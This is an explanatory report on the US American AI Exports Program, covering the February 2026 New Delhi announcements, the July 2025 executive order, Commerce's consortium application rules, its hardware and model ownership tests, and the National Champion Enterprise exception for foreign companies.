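# The US plan to export the full American AI stack, announced in New Delhi in February 2026

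## What did the United States announce in New Delhi?

In New Delhi on 20 February 2026, President Donald Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced additions to the American AI Exports Program: a role for foreign AI companies, a corps of technical volunteers, new financing, and work on technical standards. Trump created the programme by executive order in July 2025 to sell American artificial intelligence abroad. Companies jointly offer foreign buyers everything they need to run AI, from chips to finished applications. The Department of Commerce chooses which offers to back, and US diplomats and public lenders then help to sell them.

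Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and led the American delegation, was speaking at the India AI Impact Summit. It was the fourth in a series of government-hosted meetings on AI that began at Bletchley Park, in England, in 2023. Heads of state, foreign ministers and business leaders attended, according to a news agency report in The Tribune, *US promotes AI sovereignty and exports at India AI impact summit* (2026). The White House release, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), lists the officials who accompanied him: Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state; William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce whose agency runs the exports programme; and Sergio Gor, the US ambassador to India.

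Kratsios directed his remarks mainly at developing countries, which he described as "falling behind developed economies at a fundamental inflection point". He urged them to adopt AI quickly in health care, education, energy, agriculture and public services, and to reject global governance of the technology. He argued that countries could be sovereign in AI without making all of it themselves.

### The four items

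The White House listed four initiatives. Under the first, the National Champions Initiative, the Commerce Department will include partner countries' leading AI companies in versions of the American offer customised for those countries. The trade publication MeriTalk quoted Kratsios as promising that "no country has to choose between completing the stack and developing domestic AI".

The second is a new branch of the Peace Corps, the US agency that has sent volunteers abroad since 1961. Kratsios called it the U.S. Tech Corps, but it now appears on official pages as the Tech Prosperity Corps. Its volunteers would provide what officials call last-mile support, which means helping a clinic or school start using an AI application after it has been bought. A US official told Bloomberg that the corps would deploy as many as 5,000 volunteers and advisers over five years (*US Plans Peace Corps Revamp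 to Gain Edge in AI Over China*, 2026). The official also said the aim was to steer countries away from Chinese technology, though the White House release does not mention China.

The third item was a fund that the Treasury would launch at the World Bank to help countries overcome obstacles to adopting AI. Kratsios told the summit it was needed because "the AI stack is expensive." Several US agencies would add their own programmes, though the lists of agencies differ. The White House named the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation, the State Department and the Small Business Administration. According to MeriTalk, Kratsios named the first two in his speech, along with the Trade and Development Agency and the Millennium Challenge Corporation. Neither list included a total. The only sum in MeriTalk's report is $200 million for a State Department programme, announced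 the day before, to fund AI-enabled smartphones across the Indo-Pacific.

The fourth item, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by itself: it might read a mailbox, find a flight and pay for it. For that to work across companies, one firm's agent needs a common way to communicate with another firm's software, and the software needs a way to establish whose agent it is dealing with and what that agent may do. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the work, with the National Science Foundation and NIST's own Information Technology Laboratory. MeriTalk set out the three strands:

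- helping industry to write standards for agents, and keeping the United States in the lead in international standards bodies
- fostering open-source protocols, the shared rules by which agents exchange messages
- research on the security and identity of agents

NIST argued that without standards "innovators may face a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". It promised research and guidelines in the following months. The White House put this item under the exports programme with the other three, but it is only loosely connected to exports. A standard for agents would be as useful to American organisations as to foreign ones, and foreign buyers could use it without joining anything. It would help exports indirectly if other countries build on protocols that American companies already follow.

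### What is in a stack

In engineering, a stack is a set of technologies in which each depends on the one beneath it. *American Technology to Power Prosperity*, the Peace Corps' recruitment page for the new corps, gives the example of a country that buys a hospital AI system that includes a tool for turning a patient's visit into clinical notes.

Suppose a doctor in one of those hospitals records a conversation with a patient. The application is the screen where the draft note appears, with buttons for correcting and signing it. It sends the recording to AI models, one of which might turn the speech into text while another turns the text into a note in the form doctors use. Those models depend on data systems. Somebody had to collect recordings in the local language and label them with correct transcripts, and every day the hospital has to move new recordings in and finished notes out to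 the right patient's file. Security measures keep outsiders from reading the files or tampering with the model. The bottom layer is the hardware. A specialised chip in a server, in a data centre that may be in another country, does the arithmetic that produces each word.

The executive order of July 2025 requires a full-stack package to include five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Security is listed fourth but has to cover all the other layers. The hardware layer includes data centre storage, networking and cloud services as well as chips and servers, so a buyer that rents computing power without owning any machines is still buying hardware as the order defines it.

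Officials use the word "stack" more loosely in speeches and press material. The White House has described it as hardware, models, software, applications and standards, which differ from the five items listed in the order. The order's list is the one that applies to companies that want to take part.

### Where the programme came from

The idea first appeared in the AI Action Plan, the administration's general statement of AI policy, which the White House published in July 2025. Its section on exports recommended that Commerce gather proposals from groups of companies for full-stack packages. After Commerce chose among them, the State Department and the government's trade and development finance agencies would help close deals that "meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". *Promoting the Stack*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, quotes this passage and connects it with the executive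 order that Trump signed alongside the plan. The order turned the recommendation into instructions to named officials.

That order is Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). It gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until 21 October 2025, to establish the programme in consultation with the secretary of state and the director of OSTP. Commerce then had to issue a public call for proposals from consortia, the groups of companies that offer a package together. The order set no date for the call itself, but once Commerce issued it, companies would have at most 90 days to respond. Each proposal had to:

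- contain all five layers, with a statement of how far the hardware is made in the United States
- name the countries or regional blocs it was aimed at
- explain in outline who would build, own and operate the data centres
- specify what federal help the companies wanted
- comply with US export controls, rules on outbound investment and policies on end users

The secretary of commerce chooses among the proposals after consulting the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the director of OSTP. The selected proposals become "priority AI export packages" and get priority access to federal financing tools, which the order lists as direct loans and loan guarantees, equity investment, co-financing, insurance against political risk, credit guarantees, technical assistance and feasibility studies. The Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee of agencies under the secretary of state, coordinates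 these tools. The order also makes the secretary of state responsible for a single government-wide strategy for exporting American AI, for encouraging partner countries to adopt rules that suit American systems, and for analysing foreign regulations that put American products at a disadvantage.

None of this came with new money. An executive order cannot appropriate funds, and this one applies "subject to the availability of appropriations". It directed existing lenders and insurers to prioritize certain AI deals. The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade association, gave its members a fair summary in *President Trump Seeks to Export “American AI Technology Stack”*, saying that companies may seek federal support in competing for business abroad. It also began asking members how the government should carry out the order.

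When Commerce's International Trade Administration launched the programme in October 2025, it put a similar question to industry as a whole through a request for public comments (Edwards, 2026, *Kratsios Highlights US AI Export, Adoption Initiatives at India AI Impact Summit*). It asked, among other things, how companies should form consortia and what federal support would be useful to them.

### What February added

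The exports programme had existed on paper for seven months when Kratsios spoke in New Delhi, and Commerce had been working on it since the autumn. It had not yet made a sale, though readers of the February headlines could easily have thought it was already operating. The Peace Corps told prospective volunteers that placements would open after "the launch of and initial sales made through" the programme, perhaps in the spring of 2026.

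The Tech Corps was the most clearly new of the four items. The July order does not mention volunteers, and the financing it offers ends with the deal. The National Champions Initiative was also a new policy, though it did not reverse anything in the Federal Register text. The order had asked companies to disclose how much of their hardware was American-made and had neither invited nor excluded foreign partners, whereas the initiative gave them an official place.

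The financing was partly new. The order already included loans, guarantees, insurance and feasibility studies, under powers that Congress had granted years before. In February the United States announced AI-specific programmes at several of the agencies that hold those powers, along with the World Bank fund. The fund is different because the World Bank belongs to its member governments and lends on its own terms.

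The administration also presented the plan differently in New Delhi. Trump's order aimed to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", to strengthen ties with allies and secure American technological dominance. In New Delhi, Kratsios told potential customers that the United States wanted to work with local technologies, data and languages, "rather than imposing global standards or pursuing vendor-lock-in", as quoted by MeriTalk. The two statements can be reconciled, since a country may choose to adopt American standards. But the first was written for an American audience and the second for buyers, so any assessment of the plan should consider both.

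### The agencies involved

The plan draws on a dozen bodies, most of them little known outside Washington.

| Body | Usual work | Part in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Advises the president on science and technology | Kratsios's office; advises Commerce on the choice of packages |
| International Trade Administration (Commerce) | Helps US companies to export | Runs the exports programme |
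| Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (Commerce) | Writes and enforces export controls | Decides on licences for controlled items, such as advanced chips |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (Commerce) | Develops measurement methods and voluntary standards | Leads the work on AI agents |
| State Department | Conducts foreign policy | Chairs the committee that coordinates finance |
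| Treasury | Manages public finances and US dealings with the World Bank | Sets up the World Bank fund |
| Export-Import Bank | Lends to foreign buyers of US goods and guarantees such loans | Finances purchases |
| International Development Finance Corporation | Invests in and insures projects, mainly in developing countries | Offers equity, co-financing and political risk insurance |
| Trade and Development Agency | Pays for studies that prepare projects for US suppliers | Funds feasibility studies and technical assistance |
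| Millennium Challenge Corporation | Makes grants to poorer countries that meet tests of good government | Has a new AI programme, according to Kratsios |
| Small Business Administration | Supports small US companies | Offers finance to smaller suppliers |
| Peace Corps | Sends American volunteers abroad | Recruits and places the technical volunteers |

### Promoting exports and controlling them

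Two of the bodies in the table are part of the same department. The International Trade Administration encourages companies to sell abroad, while BIS decides which exports need permission.

That permission is an export licence. Most American goods don't need one. For a sensitive item, such as an advanced AI chip, the exporter has to check what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and how they will use it. If the rules require a licence, the exporter applies to BIS and describes the buyer and the intended use. BIS consults other departments, usually State, Defense and Energy, and then approves the sale, approves it with conditions (regular reports on where the chips are, for example) or refuses it. Shipping without a required licence is an offence.

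In the hospital example, the doctor's application is unlikely to raise difficulties, but the accelerators that run the models might. If the country wants them in a domestic data centre, the whole package may depend on a BIS decision about the accelerators alone.

A company can export without the government's backing, even if Commerce has declined to back its package. Backing brings finance and diplomatic attention but, under the July order, not an export licence. The Federal Register's list of tools for priority packages does not include licences, and applicants must comply with export controls. A consortium could therefore win the government's endorsement and still have to wait for permission to ship. How often that happens depends on how widely the licence requirement applies. The AI diffusion framework, a January 2025 rule, would have extended the requirement to advanced chips worldwide,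 so its fate matters to the exports programme.

### "AI", "SI" and the two names of the Tech Corps

The programme is now listed as the American SI Exports Program. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that he had already tried out the name at the UN General Assembly and then in a poll of his social media followers. The order's stated reason is that today's systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

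Only the vocabulary has changed. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that SI covers exactly what federal law already defines as AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The hospital's transcription tool therefore counts as Super Intelligence. The technology industry uses "superintelligence", usually one word, for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, and the exports programme does not claim to sell one.

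The order requires agencies to use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old one. Stanciuc adds that Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition of SI for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. Agencies have complied unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on pages of the State and Energy departments. Both terms also appear on the Commerce Department's gateway for AI exporters, the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). The page dates from March, and officials edited it three days after the order, but the file name of its banner image still reads "National AI Center".

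The Tech Corps became the Tech Prosperity Corps between late February and early June 2026, more than three months before Trump signed the order on SI, so the new name did not come from that order. The Peace Corps called it the Tech Corps on 20 February, and the alumni network Peace Corps Connect reproduced that wording the same day in *Peace Corps Launches Tech Corps Initiative* (2026). By 11 June the network was using the longer name, in *Hard Corps* (2026).

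Officials also altered the original announcements at some point. The Peace Corps (2026) and White House releases now use "Tech Prosperity Corps" throughout, with no note of the change or the reason for it. The Peace Corps release still has its February date and the old name in its web address. The White House kept "AI" in its release, which the September order allows for older documents.

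## How does a group of companies get its package promoted?

A consortium that wants the government to promote its package has to send the Commerce Department a proposal and convince the secretary of commerce that doing so would serve the national interest. Trump's July 2025 order only outlined these proposals. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) set out the detailed rules in April 2026. The department accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June, the full 90 days that the order allowed.

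This call was for pre-set consortia, which make a standing offer. They could apply without a buyer or a particular deal in mind. Commerce wanted a set of complete packages that American officials could show to foreign governments and companies at any time. Consortia that form around a single deal had to wait for a later round.

### Who has to belong to the consortium

Every consortium has one anchor member, which submits the proposal through Commerce's online portal and is the department's only point of contact. The anchor must be incorporated under US law and have its principal place of business in the United States, and its ultimate parent, if it has one, must also be American. The American subsidiary of a German or Japanese electronics group could therefore join a consortium but not lead one.

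An anchor must also affirm that it has experience selling abroad and can manage delivery in several countries. Another condition excludes companies that are American on paper but majority-owned by a country of concern or by one of its companies or citizens.

The rules for the rest of the group are looser. The members don't need to set up a joint venture or take any other legal form, and Commerce set no minimum or maximum number. But it does require the largest supplier in each layer, by value, to be a member. Companies measure that value by the ex-factory price of goods and the contract value of services. Suppose the data layer of a hospital package costs $3 million, with $2 million going to a company that labels recordings and $1 million to one that provides the software to move them around. The labelling company has to join, but the software company can stay outside as a subcontractor.

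One company can cover several layers of the stack, so a consortium may be small. A company can also join several consortia and have a different role in each. For example, a cloud provider might lead its own package while renting computing power to a rival consortium.

A consortium mostly does not have to name subcontractors and local partners in its paperwork, unless it needs to identify them to work out how much of its hardware is American. But for the hardware, data and application layers, the anchor's description of the package must also cover the two highest-value providers after the consortium's members.

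### What each layer must contain

A pre-set consortium has to offer something in all five layers, even if a buyer later takes only two or three. The Department of Commerce promised to interpret the layers "expansively", so that companies could propose products they were able to deploy. The table combines the notice's requirements with the plainer descriptions in *AI Consortia*, Commerce's guide for applicants.

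| Layer | What it can contain | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, accelerators, storage, networking, cloud services, data centres and their cooling | Presumption in favour of packages with at least 51 percent US content |
| Data systems | Tools for collecting, cleaning, labelling and managing data | No member from a country of concern |
| Models | Large general-purpose models or more specialised ones | US persons or entities own and control at least 51 percent of the model's owner |
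| Security | Protection for the models, the data and the infrastructure beneath them | No member from a country of concern |
| Applications | Finished software or devices for a sector or task, such as teaching, farming, law or defence | No member from a country of concern |

A company does not have to make chips to put together a package. Salesforce, which sells business software, assembled one that Commerce later designated. It runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Informatica software handles the data. Salesforce supplies some of the models and takes others from outside companies, and customers use them through its platform for AI agents.

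### Who may own the suppliers

"American" in the programme's name applies mainly to the hardware and the models. In the other three layers, a company from Kenya or Finland can be the largest supplier, provided it has no disqualifying tie to a country of concern. Commerce takes its list of those countries from section 8521 of the 2026 defence authorisation act. A company has such a tie if it is incorporated or has its principal place of business in a listed country, or if that country, or an entity or national of it, owns or controls the company through a majority voting or equity interest.

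The test for models applies to whoever owns the intellectual property. US persons or entities must own and control at least 51 percent of that owner, and no country of concern, or entity or national of one, may own or control it "through a voting or ownership interest". The tests for the other layers include the word "majority" but this one does not, so on a literal reading, a minority stake that carried control would be enough to exclude the model. Commerce did not explain how a listed company with shareholders worldwide should calculate its American share.

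A package can include an open-weight model even if the model's developer fails an ownership test. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so others can run and modify it on their own machines. Another company must then pass both ownership tests and provide the deployment, integration, fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), security and support that make the model part of the package. For example, an American company could build a package around a model from Mistral, a French developer.

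Commerce will not designate any consortium that uses open-weight models developed by companies from countries of concern, such as China's DeepSeek, no matter who hosts or adapts the models. It is less clear whether this excludes a model that an American company has made by retraining a Chinese one. The notice contains no rule on derived models, so an applicant would have to ask.

The bar on countries of concern applies to subcontractors and local implementation partners as well as members. Local implementation partners are the companies in the buyer's country that install the system, train its users and maintain it. A Malaysian installer with a Chinese majority owner, for example, could not work on a package. Anchors therefore have to check these companies, even though they may never have to name them to Commerce.

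The law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) describes the call as excluding Chinese companies and technologies. That may be slightly too strong for hardware. Commerce requires consortia to disclose any product or service in the hardware layer that comes from a company tied to a country of concern, whether or not the company is a member, and this requirement would have little point if every such item were forbidden. Most likely, a consortium may buy a Chinese power supply or cable as an ordinary component but has to declare it, and officials then weigh it as a security matter. The notice does not define "subcontractor", so it is unclear what separates a subcontractor from a supplier.

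Commerce can exempt a National Champion Enterprise (a foreign company that supplies a package for its own country) from the American tests for hardware and models, but not from the general bar on countries of concern.

### A hardware layer worth $200 million

If a consortium shows, "through reasonable efforts", that US content makes up at least 51 percent of the total value of its hardware, it is presumed to pass the hardware test and does not have to argue the point further. For hardware worth $200 million, that means at least $102 million of US content.

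Commerce defines US content as the share of value that comes from manufacturing in the United States, including the cost of US inputs, US assembly and US services associated with the manufacturing. A product sold by an American company can therefore have low US content. American companies design most of the leading AI accelerators, but factories in Taiwan make many of them. Accelerators are usually the most expensive part of an AI data centre, so chips made abroad can lower the US share for the whole layer.

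Here is how that might work, with invented figures in millions of dollars. In the first version, all the accelerators come from foreign factories and contain some American inputs. In the second, the consortium replaces a few with equally priced accelerators from an American factory.

| Item | Total value | US content, all accelerators made abroad | US content, some made in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
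| Accelerators | 100 | 20 | 32 |
| Servers | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| Networking and storage | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Cooling and power equipment | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 200 | 90 | 102 |
| Share | | 45% | 51% |

Because the test covers the layer as a whole, no single item has to reach 51 percent. The accelerators in the second version are still two-thirds foreign by value, but the package passes because the servers and cooling equipment make up for them. A consortium that could not get American-made accelerators might add other American equipment instead, but this raises the share more slowly because each addition also raises the total. Starting with $90 million of American content out of $200 million, the consortium would need to add about $24.5 million of wholly American equipment to reach 51 percent, about twice the $12 million it had to shift in the table.

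At 45 percent, the consortium loses the presumption but may still win designation. Commerce may ask it for adjustments, such as a change of supplier. If the consortium cannot make them, it has to rely on the rest of its case. The notice is somewhat inconsistent about how hard that would be. One passage treats the hardware test as a requirement unless the secretary grants a case-by-case exception, and refers to the provision on National Champion Enterprises. A later passage states that a proposal below the threshold "is not automatically disqualified", without limiting this to foreign champions. Only the later passage deals directly with a shortfall, so an all-American consortium at 45 percent would have reason to apply anyway. A consortium at 51 percent has no automatic right to designation either.

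A bigger problem is how to count an American company's design work. A large part of an advanced chip's price pays for engineering and profit rather than manufacturing. The definition refers to services associated with manufacturing but does not mention chip design, patents or profit. If Commerce counted all of these, the foreign-made accelerators in the example might contribute far more than $20 million, and the package could pass without a change of supplier. If it counted only physical production, many packages built on the newest chips would have difficulty qualifying. The definition is also hard to apply to cloud services, which belong to the hardware layer but are not manufactured.

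A pre-set consortium also has to make this calculation before it has an order, so its figures describe the configuration it expects to sell. A customer may want more accelerators or fewer servers, but the notice does not require the consortium to recalculate at the time of sale.

### Naming a market and making the case

Each proposal has to identify the foreign competition in at least one target country or regional bloc and explain why the offer there would advance US interests. Letters of intent from buyers are welcome but optional, as are plans for training local workers and details of the power supply or fibre connections a project would need.

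In the national interest statement, an applicant has to describe how its package would serve the order's aims of extending American leadership in AI and making other countries less dependent on AI from US adversaries. If the package includes a National Champion Enterprise, the applicant also has to justify that company's role.

Commerce indicated that a proposal has a stronger case if demand is already evident and US officials could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. For the hospital package, the anchor might show that a health ministry is about to buy a transcription system, that a Chinese company is competing for the contract, and that the ministry would welcome an American loan. A consortium targeting customers who already buy American would have a weaker case, although Commerce can designate a package for any foreign market.

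Applicants must also provide the practical details listed in the order, such as the federal help they want. The notice also requires them to describe the package's privacy and security measures and name the American cybersecurity standards, or comparable ones for the target market, that those measures meet. They must identify any items, destinations or uses that may raise export-control questions and explain how they ensure compliance. They can leave out the end user if they don't yet know who it will be. Commerce wanted this preliminary information to speed up a later licence application.

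### The review

Companies first send their proposals to the National AI Center (now the National SI Center), the International Trade Administration's gateway for AI exporters. Commerce's chief technology officer, Moksh Jawa, said in the summer that the center also planned to work with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, on evaluating AI for government use (Smith, 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*). A company may therefore deal with the same office about selling to the US government and selling abroad.

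Commerce first checks that a proposal is complete, and can ask the applicant to clarify it. Its notice allows 14 days for this in one part and 14 business days in another. Commerce then reviews the substance in consultation with State, Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War), Energy and OSTP, as the order requires.

Commerce considers whether the proposal complies with the rules, how far it would advance the order's aims, what national security risks it carries, and how good its cybersecurity is. It does not use a fixed scoring formula, and can weigh these factors differently depending on the package and the market. For example, officials can accept a package with less American hardware for a country where a Chinese competitor is close to winning. This flexibility also makes decisions hard for applicants to predict and for outsiders to check.

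Commerce set no cap on the number of packages and committed to designating every proposal it found to be in the national interest. This helps applicants, but it also makes designation less useful for setting a package apart, because a buyer may find several approved packages that do much the same thing. Commerce received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), and announced the first 33 designations on 16 November.

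Commerce aimed, but was not required, to decide within 60 calendar days of finding a proposal complete. For a proposal that arrived on the last day, 30 June, and needed no clarification, the longer version of the completeness check would have ended around 21 July and the 60 days around 19 September. The first public announcement came eight weeks after that. Requests for clarification may explain some of the delay. Commerce notifies companies it turns down, and they can apply again if they explain what they have changed.

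### What designation is worth

A designated package goes on the public menu that US officials show to foreign buyers. Beyond that, the International Trade Administration offers "one or more" of the following, and only when officials judge it to be in the US interest:

- priority in government-to-government contacts, including introductions to foreign officials and advocacy for particular deals
- a place at the programme's events
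- priority consideration in export control matters, including the review of licence applications for particular sales
- priority in referring requests for finance to the agencies that might provide it

The licensing benefit could matter a lot, because a delay over chips can hold up the rest of a package. It is also becoming relevant in more countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in November, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for an American-headquartered company that meets reporting conditions. A consortium selling to a locally owned data centre in Jakarta would want BIS to take up its application early. But priority affects only the order in which officials handle applications, and the notice does not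 commit BIS to a deadline.

The financial benefit is weaker than the programme's publicity implies. In *AI Consortia*, the Department of Commerce promises designated groups "priority access to federal financing", but under the notice they get priority in being referred to a lender, which then applies its own legal powers and lending standards. The programme's front page, the Department of Commerce's *Accelerating American AI across the world*, is closer to the notice in offering to "route and expedite financing requests". The law firm Pillsbury was also cautious, telling clients that designated packages "may" receive these forms of help (Pillsbury (2026)).

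Commerce attached a list of disclaimers to the benefits. Designation does not:

- guarantee an export licence or any other authorisation
- guarantee finance, insurance, technical assistance or other federal support
- guarantee that US officials will advocate for the consortium in any particular way
- guarantee that a foreign buyer will choose the package
- prevent Commerce from supporting another designated consortium, or a company outside the programme, for the same opportunity

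A consortium could spend months on its application and then see American diplomats back a competitor that never applied. Members also remain fully subject to antitrust law, which matters if they normally compete with one another and now want to set a joint price. They pay their own application costs, but these are low for a large exporter that already has foreign customers and a compliance department, and a designation might bring it an introduction or a quicker licence. A smaller company may find it easier to join as a member and leave the paperwork to the anchor.

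### Consortia for a single deal

Many buyers do not want a whole stack. A health ministry that already rents computing power from a cloud company may need only the transcription model and the application that doctors use. A pre-set consortium can sell it those two layers, but only after assembling and submitting all five. An on-demand consortium forms for a specific opportunity and has to cover only the layers the deal requires. In this case, the model developer and the application company could apply together without a chip supplier.

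When Commerce announced the call on 16 March, it described a single selection process for both types (Department of Commerce, 2026), and the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg told its clients in *AI Export Promotion Advanced by DOC* that the call included both. But the notice that came into effect two weeks later admitted only pre-set consortia and left the rest to future guidance. Companies therefore needed a complete stack to apply at that point, whether or not they had a customer.

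Commerce announced the on-demand round in November, along with its first designations, and said applications would open on 30 November. Stan reports that companies can apply for single deals without offering the full stack. Companies must base each application on a specific export opportunity with foreign demand already identified, according to the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

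| | Pre-set consortium | On-demand consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Standing offer to one or more markets | One identified export opportunity |
| Foreign demand | Helps the case, but no buyer needed | Required |
| Layers | All five | Only those the deal needs |
| Applications | 1 April to 30 June 2026 | From 30 November 2026 |

Trump's order called for a full-stack package from every consortium, a requirement the on-demand round relaxes. The April notice imposed the ownership tests only on pre-set proposals, so they do not automatically apply to on-demand ones. The 51 percent presumption would be especially awkward to apply because it covers hardware, and the two companies selling transcription to the health ministry would not be supplying any.

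## What can foreign companies do under the National Champions Initiative?

A foreign company can easily join an American consortium, but it usually needs special permission to supply the AI model or the largest share of the hardware. It can get that permission only for its own country. The Commerce Department set these limits in April 2026. They are tighter than the White House implied in February, when it promised that Commerce "will incorporate partner nations' leading AI companies" into the packages for their countries.

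Foreign membership had been an open question since the autumn of 2025. The Commerce Department asked industry about it in its first consultation, MeriTalk reported. In its *AI Exports Program Comments*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the department to embrace "international engagement in prospective consortia". In *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), the Berlin think tank GPPi found some enthusiasm in the responses of the European companies Nokia, Ericsson, Schneider Electric, SAP and Siemens.

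### What the April rule allows

The call for proposals opened most positions in a consortium to foreign companies but restricted the positions that matter most to a country with AI ambitions. Commerce may "in exceptional cases" designate a package in which a foreign company is the largest hardware supplier, provides the models, or both. Commerce calls such a company a National Champion Enterprise. The table assumes a company that has no disqualifying tie to a country of concern but fails the American ownership test for models.

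| Position in the package | Open to any foreign member? | Open to a National Champion Enterprise at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor member | No | No |
| Largest hardware supplier | No | Yes |
| Smaller hardware supplier | Yes | Yes, but it needs no exception |
| Supplier of a closed model | No | Yes |
| Developer of an open-weight model that a qualifying American company deploys and supports | Yes | Yes, but it needs no exception |
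| Largest supplier of data systems, security or applications | Yes | Yes, but it needs no exception |

A National Champion Enterprise can supply most of a package's value and still not lead the consortium. The anchor, which submits the proposal, must name the foreign companies it wants Commerce to treat as champions and explain how including them would serve the American national interest. A foreign company cannot apply for the status by itself, so it needs an American company that wants it as a partner.

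The purpose also changed. In February the White House said the initiative would show American technology building up other countries' "domestic AI capabilities". Under the April notice, the secretary of commerce must find that the foreign company's participation advances the US national interest. A consortium does not have to include a local company, or show that one it includes will benefit.

GPPi warns that leaving these exemptions to Commerce's discretion could in theory allow cronyism. The call includes no examples of an exceptional case. An anchor can guess that a champion with government contracts at home and a Chinese rival would be a good candidate, but there is no precedent.

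The International Trade Administration notice is also unclear about models. One sentence extends the exception to any foreign company that provides models, while another reserves the title of National Champion Enterprise for the company providing the highest value in that layer. Suppose a package for India uses an American model for most tasks and a small Indian one for speech. The Indian developer fails the ownership test, which applies to every model's owner, yet it isn't the main model supplier. Commerce would presumably still consider an exception, since it would be odd to admit a dominant foreign supplier and turn away a minor one, but a careful anchor would ask Commerce first.

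### An Indian developer at home and in Kenya

Suppose an Indian company has built a model that transcribes medical conversations in Hindi and Tamil. Indian investors own nearly all of the company, which sells access to the model without publishing the weights. An American cloud provider wants to include the model in a package for Indian hospitals. The cloud provider would be the anchor and the largest hardware supplier, and other American companies would handle security and the application.

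Only the model in this package fails the ordinary tests, so the anchor names its Indian developer as a proposed National Champion Enterprise. The anchor might argue that hospitals need a model trained on Indian speech, that they would otherwise adapt a free Chinese one, and that each hospital using the Indian model would rent American computing power. If Commerce refuses, the anchor can replace the model with an American one and reapply.

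Suppose Commerce agrees, and two years later the developer has added Swahili and the same consortium wants to equip clinics in Kenya. The Indian developer cannot be a National Champion Enterprise there, because Commerce can grant the status only for packages sold in a company's home country. This is true even if its Swahili model is the best available or the Kenyan health ministry has asked for it by name. A Kenyan developer could qualify for the exception.

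The Indian company would still have several ways into the Kenyan market:

- It could join the consortium in another role, for example by labelling Swahili recordings or building the application that nurses use. It could be the largest supplier in either of those layers.
- It could publish the model's weights and let a qualifying American company deploy, adapt and support the model. It would then give up some control over its main asset, and probably some of the income.
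- It could sell at least 51 percent of itself to American owners who also took control, after which it would pass the ordinary test but would hardly be an Indian champion.
- It could sell to Kenya outside the programme, without American diplomats or priority in licensing.

The home-country limit also matters when a consortium aims its package at a regional bloc such as the European Union. GPPi gives the example of Mistral, which could supply the models in a package for France if American companies provided the hardware and other layers. But France is Mistral's only home country, so the consortium could not use the exception to sell the same package with a closed Mistral model in Germany, even though the two countries share a single market. An American model developer in the same consortium could sell in both countries.

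### HUMAIN, NTT and Cohere

The packages that Commerce selected in November 2026 include foreign companies such as Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, Japan's NTT and Canada's Cohere. Their inclusion does not show that Commerce granted any of them an exception as a National Champion Enterprise, because a member needs that status only if it is the largest hardware supplier or provides a model that fails the ownership test. A company can hold the status only in a package for its own country.

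HUMAIN is the hardest of the three to classify. It belongs to the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and its business ranges from data centres to AI applications. A year before the selection, AMD (2025) announced a joint venture in which HUMAIN provides the data centre capacity, AMD provides the accelerators and Cisco provides other critical infrastructure. The partners planned a first phase of 100 megawatts and up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. By the end of August 2026, AMD accelerators connected by Cisco networking were running in Saudi Arabia, and Cisco (2026) reported that they were serving HUMAIN's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond".

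Whether a company in HUMAIN's position needs an exception may depend on how the customer pays. For example, the hardware layer of a package for Saudi hospitals might cost $50 million, with $25 million going to AMD for accelerators, $10 million to Cisco for equipment and $15 million to HUMAIN for space and power in its data centres. AMD is then the largest supplier, and HUMAIN is an ordinary member. If HUMAIN instead buys the equipment itself and rents computing power to the hospitals for $50 million, it appears to supply the entire layer by contract value. The package then needs an exception, even though the machines and their location are the same. That exception would not cover customers "beyond" the kingdom if the consortium offered the package in their countries.

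HUMAIN also sells a smaller product with AMD, a ready-made system for Saudi companies that want to use AI without building a large data centre. Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026) lists the product's target industries as oil and gas, financial services and manufacturing. In a package built around this kind of product, HUMAIN could supply the applications without an exception, but it would need one to supply its own closed model.

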